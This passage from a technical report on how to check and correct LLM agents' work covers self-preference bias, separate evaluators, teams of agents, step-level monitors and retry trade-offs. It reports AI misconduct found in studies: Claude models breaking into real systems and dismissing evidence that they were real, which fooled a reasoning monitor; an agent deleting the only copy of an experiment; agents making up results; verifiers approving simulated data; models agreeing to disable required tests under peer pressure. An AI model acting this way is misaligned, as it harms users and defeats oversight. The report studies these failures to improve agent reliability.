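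The loss came mainly from broken patches, whose ratings rose while those of working patches changed less. The bias therefore adds misses but has little effect on false alarms. Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias, meaning that a model judges the same work more favourably when the conversation implies that the work is its own.

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a companion test with security ratings, average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model, or gave no author. Telling the model to judge the patch as if a stranger had written it is therefore unlikely to be a substitute for starting a new conversation. (Prompts that ask specifically for bugs are a separate case, discussed under predicting success.) Extra reasoning did not remove the bias either, although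 the researchers varied the amount only for security ratings. So a reasoning model that readily corrects a planted error can still judge its finished work too favorably.

Asking the model to check its work in the same conversation is easy to implement and lets the harness reuse earlier computation, but the damage to the check is easy to miss. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the format presented them as Claude's own. A team that tested its checker on stored patches from another model would therefore have seen no problem. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, so the size of the loss in a run of several hundred steps is unknown. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also moves the review to a new session, on the hypothesis that this removes the trigger for the blind spot, but it does not measure the blind spot directly.

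### When a different model helps

On these patches, a different model and the same model in a fresh context both reached 0.99. A second model is more useful where the first one's knowledge or taste is at fault, because a fresh context doesn't fix those faults.

One such taste is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. This can be harmless, since a strong model's own answer may be the better one. But in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that six recent models, tested on tasks from the group's own work, preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round, which included graphic design and planning research projects. Few such tasks come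 with a test suite, so a builder is likely to have a model judge the work.

Earlier work that Khullar and colleagues review attributes self-preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own text is predictable to them. A model's own text remains just as familiar to it in a fresh context. The same literature reports that models also favour the output of related models, so a second checker should preferably come from a different model family.

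### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that builds whole applications with three agents. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, the generator writes the code, and the evaluator tests the result. The evaluator is also a language model, not an external evaluator as this report uses the term. The engineer who built the harness had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre.

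The agents work in sprints, one feature at a time:

1. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. Anthropic calls the result a sprint contract.
2. The generator writes the code, reviews it and hands it over.
3. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the program's interfaces and the state of the database.
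4. The evaluator grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a hard threshold. If one grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong.

The contract sets the standard before any code is written, when there is nothing yet to defend. In one project, the contract for the third sprint, which covered a level editor, had 27 criteria. The planner leaves out detailed technical instructions because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. If the planner misreads the user's request, that error could still spread, since both other agents work from its specification.

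The project was a tool for making retro video games, built with Claude Opus 4.5. Given the same one-sentence request, a single agent produced an application that looked about right, but its games did not work. Characters appeared on screen but did not respond to input, because the code defining them was not properly connected to the code running the game. The three-agent harness planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that the engineer could play, though one level contained a wall too high to jump. It cost more than 20 times as much as the solo run. The comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect, because the harness also had a planner and a far larger budget. It also rests on one request, and the person who built the system judged the results.

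In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then argued that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in unusual cases. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. Even then, bugs remained in deeply nested features. Moving the evaluation to another agent did not by itself remove the leniency, but a separate evaluator proved much easier to make sceptical than a generator.

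When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and kept a planner and an evaluator that ran after the build. For tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead. To see why, suppose the agent in the running example got 950 of its 1,000 candidates right. The same check would catch 30 of the 50 wrong ones but also flag 95 of the right ones, so about three out of four flags would send the agent back to candidates that were already right.

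The evaluator still helped on harder tasks. The engineer asked for a music production program that runs in a browser, and building it took about four hours and $124. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Its usefulness was limited here too, because Claude cannot hear the music.

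### Teams of agents

An obvious response to one reviewer missing errors is to add more reviewers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

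With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

The researchers then had another model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than a single agent. Averaged over the five models, someone in the team noticed the harm in only 27% of runs, although nine agents had the chance. Agents that noticed were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to a colleague. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the social psychology finding that people are less likely to step in when others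 are present. Each programmer was assigned a module, but none was assigned responsibility for how the whole program behaved.

Adding review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving every programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. In each version, a programmer needed approval before finishing. Telling reviewers to test the effect on the whole system did not reliably close the gap either, nor did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. The reviewers ran on the same model as the programmers, so they may also have missed the same errors, a problem quantified in the section on estimating reliability.

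The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. The table shows the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that increase the three behaviours (testing, noticing and fixing) account for.

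| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The last column comes from a regression. The single agent's advantage shrinks from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounts for the three behaviours, hence the 84%. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the gains are causal, but they only observed the behaviours, so the explanation is less certain. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious within their own module. Some of the gain in score may also reflect a different choice between the two conflicting goals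 rather than better checking.

A second task gives weaker support. Teams built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, and again did worse than a single agent, by 12 points on average. The three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant, and a safety lead alone raised the score by less than 2 points. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one. The evidence for making one agent responsible for checking is therefore strong for the sepsis program but only suggestive for other tasks. It also comes only from Anthropic's models.

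Pressure from several teammates can also make a checker less reliable. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), teammates ask a model to approve switching off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked and in 43% to 48% when four, eight or sixteen backed the request, though the rule against it stayed the same. A separate test asked models to inspect sixteen teammates' logs for misconduct. The Gemini model Argon wrongly reported no problems in 6% of runs, while two other models, Astra and Sol, checked all sixteen logs every time.

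## Catching errors while the run is under way

A reviewer who first sees the work when it is finished may find an error that the agent could have fixed easily at the start, before other steps built on it. An agent rereads its earlier conclusions at every step, so a false belief that enters the context early becomes an input to later decisions.

Some damage also cannot be undone after the run ends. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark still counted the run as solved.

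Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how quickly agents lose the chance to recover. They studied 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked three points: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and decided the final ones. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half to show a visible sign of trouble. "Past recovery" means only that the agent did not recover, so a better-informed reviewer might have saved some of these runs after that point.

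Errors also tend to come one after another. In the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that made a mistake completed the task only 30.5% of the time, and 38.5% of the time they never detected the mistake. On the software and computer-use tasks, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Part of that increase must come from hard tasks, where agents make many unrelated mistakes. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model became less accurate after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history, so errors do cause further errors.

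A simple model from the same paper illustrates how much early repair could matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never cleared, compared with about 60% if an error has a 25% chance of being cleared at each later step. The rates are invented for illustration, but an agent that is checked only at step 100 is in the first situation, since no errors are cleared along the way.

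### Evidence that nobody used

Catching an error during the run requires evidence that something is wrong. In a November 2026 study, the source of the "Alex Turner" account, Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, a team of agents was answering research questions with web searches, files and code. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the resulting failure typically surfaced after another two thirds of the run had passed.

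| What the failed runs contained | Runs |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error before the failure surfaced | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| Such evidence in an agent's input, with no agent acting on it | 60 of those 68 (88%) |
| A warning from an agent, a tool or a verifier | 29 of 95 (31%) |
| A response that fully removed the wrong state | 0 of 95 |

In 41 of the 60 runs with unused evidence, no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In 32 runs, the evidence was already in the trajectory when the fault occurred.

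These figures come from annotations by Claude. One instance annotated each run, and no person checked a sample. People had previously marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of theirs in 59% of these. When they disagreed, Claude usually placed it earlier, often because a plan already contained the assumption that the marked step acted on. The runs come from collections released in 2025, so they involve older systems than those in use now.

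The zero in the table is also partly due to the choice of runs. The collection includes only failures, and a run in which a response removed the wrong state would probably have succeeded. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the fatal fault later than the human label did, mostly because the agent had fixed the labeled error and then failed because of another one.

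### How runs go wrong

Agents often repeat an action that has already failed. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one input to a task and compared the run with an unaltered one. In one example, notes from an earlier conversation gave a directory that did not exist and the wrong tool for opening documents, but also included an instruction to check the real tool descriptions. The agent instead guessed at argument formats until one worked at step 6. In the unaltered run, it had made the same call at step 2. It made more malformed calls at steps 15 and 21.

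Detecting repetition does not necessarily end it. Some of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined had an orchestrator, an agent that directs the others and tracks progress. The orchestrator often detected a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

An agent can also misread what a tool returns. In another AgentPerturb task, it had to decide whether a company's published profit guidance required an additional filing with the US securities regulator. The altered notes pointed it towards an internal policy document and away from earlier filings. The agent found a draft memo from the company's lawyers but never opened the final memo or the matching precedent. It correctly concluded that the rule covered only completed periods, then deferred to the draft and gave the opposite answer.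 Such misreadings started 10 of the 95 failures in Wang and colleagues' study and took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented facts.

Twenty-five of those failures began when the agent made something up. In one case, an agent needed a key to use a mapping service and passed the tool the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY". The tool reported success. A check of the tool's reply alone would have found nothing wrong, but a rule that every stored fact must have a source would have rejected whatever the tool returned. Wang and colleagues judged that recording sources was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, although they did not rerun any of them to test it. Rahman and colleagues found a run that passed a benchmark's final test even though the agent had made up a result it should have computed.

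Drift from the goal is harder to see when every step looks sensible. One AgentPerturb task asked how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct calculation multiplies the target's earnings ($466 million) by the difference between the buyer's valuation ratio (17.1) and the acquisition's (4.5), which gives $5,871.6 million. The researchers removed the buyer's ratio from the agent's notes but left it in the slide deck, where it appeared twice. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition. Its arithmetic was right, but it had answered a different question. The request had told it to hold the buyer's ratios constant, but the agent dismissed that as irrelevant. In a team of agents, the goal can get lost before work begins. Of the 95 failed runs, 10 failed because the task was handed off badly, typically because a manager passed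 on a garbled or substituted version and the agents never saw the real question.

Verifiers approved work despite evidence against it. In a run to find gyms, a verifier noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of the runs, but the verifiers had missed different things. Some needed to trace a claimed fact to its source, some to look at the environment again, and some to compare the task with the user's original request. A general instruction to verify carefully doesn't specify any of these checks.

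The harness can also produce the wrong answer itself. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a web-browsing agent and other specialists. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the script around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the text of the original logs, so the result does not depend on Claude's annotations. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25 failures, usually the web-browsing agent. A harness can avoid this confusion by recording the crash and marking any answer it fills in. About 16 of the 95 runs in the main study ended this way, which also gave their agents less chance to use the evidence they had.

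### Obvious errors and quiet ones

How often agents catch an error depends a good deal on whether anything in the run signals it. AgentPerturb altered tasks by removing information, adding irrelevant material or inserting mistakes in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Each altered task could still be completed by valid means. Across ten models, average scores fell by 21.8% on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other.

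The researchers then read all 30 trajectories in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem clearly, concluded that it could not finish, and stopped without asking the user. At the first visible error, the agent most often accepted a corrupted value and used it in later work, which happened in 13 runs. Because all 30 trajectories are failures by one model, which had the largest drop of the ten on one of the benchmarks, the count is weak evidence of how often agents in general miss altered inputs. An agent may also doubt something without writing it down.

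In a separate analysis of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, giving a tool a false description cut the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool cut it by about 5. Each figure comes from a different set of 19 altered tasks. A missing tool causes an error when the agent calls it, but a misdescribed one may still run. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from a study that planted faults in tools. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in 59% when it returned a wrong but believable value.

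An agent may be unable to recover from even an obvious error when the fault lies in the model. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, simulated memory faults by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a model. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, so the damaged model had to detect and correct the resulting errors itself. The table gives the results on a benchmark of tool-using agents.

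| Model | Malformed tool calls: task completed anyway | Endless repetition of one token: task completed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

Some agents recovered from malformed calls by noticing that the intended change had not happened and issuing a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification and rewrote it. The zeros for repeated tokens are partly due to the harness, which counted a turn without a valid action as no progress and ended the run. With other faults, the agent still wrote fluently and produced valid actions. Checking an action's format cannot catch these faults because the error is in the content, such as an incorrect number.

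Agents can also notice contrary evidence and explain it away. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines cases where Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from one Claude Mythos 5 incident, one at a time, to separate instances of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1% of its actions. This is partly because the separate instances had to say whether the output was real, whereas the model in the run ignored that question at 27% of its actions. But at the other 72%, it described the output as part of a simulation. In July, Anthropic had accepted the models' stated belief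 that their targets were simulated. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor would have accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

### Alarms from simple measurements

A monitor can instead track measurements of each step without following the agent's argument. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that adds less than a millisecond per step. Asking a second model to judge every step can cost more than running the agent. The basic version uses three groups of signals:

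- a numerical fingerprint of the step's text, computed from its sequences of characters;
- how uncertain the model was about the tokens it produced;
- facts about the action, including its type, how long it took, the length of the output and whether it returned an error.

The monitor learns from successful runs only. It predicts the measurements for the next step and compares them with what happens. A large prediction error means that the step was unusual for a healthy run. One unusual step is often harmless, so the monitor adds up the evidence using a cumulative sum, a method that statisticians have used since the 1950s to detect lasting changes:

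*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − κ).

Here *z*ₜ is the surprise at step *t*, measured relative to healthy runs, and κ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. Ordinary steps pull the sum back towards zero, where it stops. The alarm goes off when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose that κ is 0.5 and θ is 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise *z* | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
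| Cumulative sum *S* | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The alarm goes off at step 6, although every step's surprise is below 2. A single surprise of 3 would raise the sum from zero to 2.5, and ordinary steps would then lower it again. Dubey's monitor keeps a separate sum for each group of signals and uses the highest, because averaging them would hide a change that affects only a few measurements.

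To keep false alarms within a budget of 5%, Dubey takes the highest sum that each healthy run reaches and sets the threshold θ so that only 5% of those runs exceed it. On simulated measurements, the monitor detected 70.7% of failures, with false alarms in 4.4% of healthy runs. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of real agent runs from another project, it detected 4.8% of failures at a 5% budget. If the 1,000 candidates in the running example came from separate runs, the monitor would flag about 495 of the 700 failures and 13 of the 300 successes at the simulated rates. At the AFTraj-2K rates, it would flag about 34 failures and 15 successes, so failing runs would be no more likely than successful ones to set off the alarm.

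The simulated result is a poor guide to practice because Dubey wrote the signs of failure into the measurements. The AFTraj-2K result came about because 61% of the failing runs ended within three steps of going wrong, before the sum had time to grow. The monitor caught 51% of failures in which at least nine steps followed the error. It also ranked failing runs above healthy ones fairly well across all runs, with an AUROC of 0.745, so the measurements contained more information than the alarm threshold could capture.

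With live agents and real tools, the results depended on the type of failure. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops across sets of runs, and between 66% and 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five sets that contained them. It caught at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document, and it also missed gradual drift from the goal. The 81 turns of waiting in the "Alex Turner" run look like a loop, so this kind of monitor might have stopped them, but only after the agent had renamed the account and sent the message.

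A monitor also needs new training data for each deployment. When Dubey trained a monitor on runs by a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks and tools, it performed at chance (AUROC 0.527) and flagged 75% of healthy runs. When trained on Llama's own healthy runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.885. Even a change in the sampling temperature can raise false alarms. The token-uncertainty signals added almost nothing, so a builder can use the method with a commercial model that does not reveal them.

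### Checks that run at every step

For some errors, a fixed rule works better than a statistical alarm. Dubey wrote one check that recomputes a stated total from the tool results the agent received, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, the first check caught 60% of failures and the two together caught 96%, and neither flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 healthy runs. Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so 120 later runs are a fairer test. On those, the first check caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, again with no false alarms.

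Another rule checks whether each tool result, as it arrives, has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, but no cases of most other types of failure. It almost always flagged the failures it caught within one step of the error, which is early enough to help if the harness then decides well whether to act.

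A model acting as judge can catch some failures that the measurements miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a sample of the runs, caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It recognised all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of corrupted contexts, while the statistical monitor caught every corrupted context in the same set of runs. A builder who can call a judge only occasionally might therefore use those calls to compare the agent's recent steps with the original request. The monitor and the fixed checks can still miss a wrong but plausible number from a tool, and detecting it requires a second source for that number.

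## Deciding whether to retry, undo, wait or stop

When a check flags a problem, the harness has to choose whether to warn the agent, undo the last action, start again, let the run continue, or stop and hand the work to a person. The response can do harm, because some alarms are false, and even a justified warning can lead an agent that was about to fix its mistake to make a worse one.

### When an intervention helps

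Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, run the same tasks with and without intervention and compare the outcomes. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone. Intervention recovers a share *r* of those failures and disrupts a share *d* of the successes. Then

change in success = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*,

and intervention helps only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). These letters had other meanings in the formula for Leni's spreadsheet loop, which splits recovery into detection and repair, and disruption into false alarms and the damage they cause.

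Suppose that the agent in the running example repairs a quarter of the wrong candidates that the check flags and spoils half of the flagged right ones. It gains 105 right answers and loses 15, so *r* is 15%, *d* is 5% and the threshold is 25%. The agent fails 70% of the time, which is above the threshold, and it has a net gain of 90 right answers. An agent that already gets 950 of 1,000 right would have a net loss of about 40 with the same check and the same rates of repairing and spoiling flagged answers.

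Vasudev and colleagues tested the formula with a critic, a small model trained to predict from the steps so far whether a run will fail. On runs held out from training, its AUROC was 0.94. When the critic's predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times per run.

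In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld household chores, the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The failure rate therefore exceeds the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82, and the expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The best response in the pilot gained 4.7 points, but this agreement doesn't test the formula, because the formula's inputs came from the same pilot. The full set of 202 chores is a better test. There, the best response raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, a gain of 2.8 points, whereas the pilot's rates combined with the full set's failure rate of 94% would have predicted a gain of 8 points. The pilot's rates correctly indicated a gain but overestimated its size. The pilot had too few successes to measure the disruption rate precisely.

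The same critic greatly reduced another model's accuracy. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without intervention and 38% when the harness undid actions that the critic flagged. The critic still predicted this model's failures with an AUROC of 0.90, somewhat below average. Much of the loss came from runs that ended without an answer, which rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In one such run, Qwen-3-8B was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer at once, but the critic flagged it, so the agent began a search. The critic then flagged the search, and the agent used up its steps without answering. On HotPotQA, every disruption the researchers found began with an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer.

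Changing the timing or wording of the interventions did not solve the problem. Qwen-3-8B got 57% of the HotPotQA questions right without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the harness intervened equally often but at random. The critic's predictions therefore mattered little compared with the harm of interrupting at all. Allowing interventions only after step 5 raised the score to 53%, but a similar rule removed the gain on ALFWorld. Replacing the standard warning with a specific one written by the agent's own model lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score from 36.7% to 24.7%.

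Even a perfect critic would have helped little, because the agents made poor use of corrections that arrived mid-run. If the harness had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, *d* would have been zero and the gain would have been *p*·*r*. On HotPotQA, that gain would have been 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Qwen-3-8B failed on 43% of the questions, so intervention would have rescued fewer than one in five of its failures.

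Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively. These gains assume a perfect judge of the two finished runs, and the method works only for tasks that an agent can safely do twice. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this method when *d* exceeds *r*. Otherwise, they recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching intervention on. The fall in success they report for MiniMax-M2.1 is better established than their explanation of it, because they report 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries in one place but 7.3 disruptions per recovery in another.

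### Revising the same answer repeatedly

The same trade-off applies every time an agent revises an answer. Suppose each round fixes a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *e* of the right ones. If a share *a* of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it fixes, which happens at *a* = *c*/(*c* + *e*). Each round covers a fraction *c* + *e* of the remaining distance to that limit. With *c* = 0.20 and *e* = 0.05, the limit is 80%, and an agent that starts above it gets worse:

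| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% | 51.9% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 82.4% | 80% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived a formula of this form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Liu and Meng (2026) turned the model into a rule in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* that allows revision only if *c*/*e* > *a*/(1 − *a*). This is the same as the intervention threshold, with *c* in place of *r* and *e* in place of *d*.

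Few models met that standard when Liu and Meng tested seven of them on mathematics and common-sense questions. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and did not change it for o4-mini. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that avoided losses changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Liu and Meng also lowered this rate in GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that made it verify its answer before revising. The rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2, but the prompt did not make the model much better at fixing mistakes.

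The two rates probably change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models recognise fewer and fewer of the right answers still in the loop, which would raise *e*. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of models repairing their own programs, finds that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. Early rounds would then fix the easy programs and leave the ones the model cannot fix, so *c* would fall. Both changes would lower the limit, so a builder who measured only the first round would expect too much from later rounds.

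A harness can reduce the damage from a bad revision by keeping earlier versions. In *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026), the system scores each version for signs of error. It goes back one version if the score gets clearly worse, picks the best-scoring version if the answer starts to alternate, and stops when the score settles or after three rounds. On 440 reasoning tasks, GPT-4 reached 79.8% with this system and 77.1% when it couldn't go back a version. Limiting it to one round gave 73.4%, and a fourth round added nothing. But the score is based on the model's own confidence, its agreement with itself and its assessment of its own logic. If the model is confidently and consistently wrong, the score won't trigger a return to a better version.

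### Retrying until the check passes

An agent can also discard a flagged candidate and start over. Suppose the agent in the running example does this for each of 1,000 tasks until a candidate passes the check. On every attempt, 27% of the candidates are right and pass, 28% are wrong and pass, and the check flags the other 45%. The results below assume that the attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
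|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 280 | 450 |
| 3 | 446 | 463 | 91 |
| 5 | 482 | 500 | 18 |
| No limit | 491 | 509 | 0 |

With five attempts, the agent answers 48% of the tasks correctly, compared with 30% if it had submitted its first candidates unchecked. But in every row, only 49% of the accepted answers are correct. Retrying gives the user answers to more tasks, at the same accuracy, so the number of wrong answers rises from 280 to 500.

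Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect check limits accuracy however much computing power the agent uses, because another attempt does not change the probability that a passing answer is wrong. They had models write programs, checked them with the ordinary tests from two benchmarks, and then used much more extensive tests to find out which passing programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the extensive ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. People wrote the tests, which never rejected a correct program, so an agent that relies on tests it wrote itself may do worse.

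Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose, at the other extreme, that the agent always gets 300 of the tasks right and always gets the other 700 wrong. On the first attempt, the check accepts 270 right answers and 280 wrong ones, as before. After five attempts, it has accepted all 300 right answers and 646 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are correct. Each retry gives wrong answers to the hard tasks another chance to pass the check. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and later passes came increasingly from wrong programs.

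The number of attempts worth making therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with free computing power. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero. In the running example with independent attempts, every attempt does more harm than good on average even if the harm from a wrong answer is only about equal to the benefit of a right one.

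### Letting the agent recover

Waiting is often better than any of these responses. In ReInBench, the dataset of web and desktop errors that Duan and colleagues published in October 2026, agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though a few took far longer, up to 78 steps.

| Model and tasks | Errors resolved without help |
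|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 45.6% |
| GPT-5, web | 32.8% |

The web figure comes from different tasks and a different harness, so it does not show that GPT-5 is worse at recovering. In a direct comparison on the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led its predecessor by 20.6 points.

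Given these figures, it is probably better to wait a few steps before intervening. On the desktop tasks, a new error had a 55% chance of eventually being resolved. About half of the recoveries came within two steps, so an error that remained after that had a chance of roughly 38% or less. Intervening at that point is less likely to disturb an agent that was about to correct the error, so waiting raises *p* among the runs where the harness intervenes. But waiting also risks intervening too late. In the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, half of the failing agents were past recovery by about step 12.

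It may also be worth giving an agent more attempts at an error if it has already fixed one of the same type. When the same type of error came up again in the run, the agent resolved it 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for errors of a different type. Some of that difference may only mean that certain types are easy to fix. Even one unresolved error seems to be enough to make failure likely. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they resolved all their errors, 18.0% when they resolved some, and 20.6% when they resolved none.

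Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to judge, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that agents would not resolve, and about 70% of its warnings were right. The researchers did not try any interventions, so whether acting on these predictions would raise success is unknown. Vasudev and colleagues' experiments with a critic give reason to doubt that it would.

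### Undoing what the agent has done

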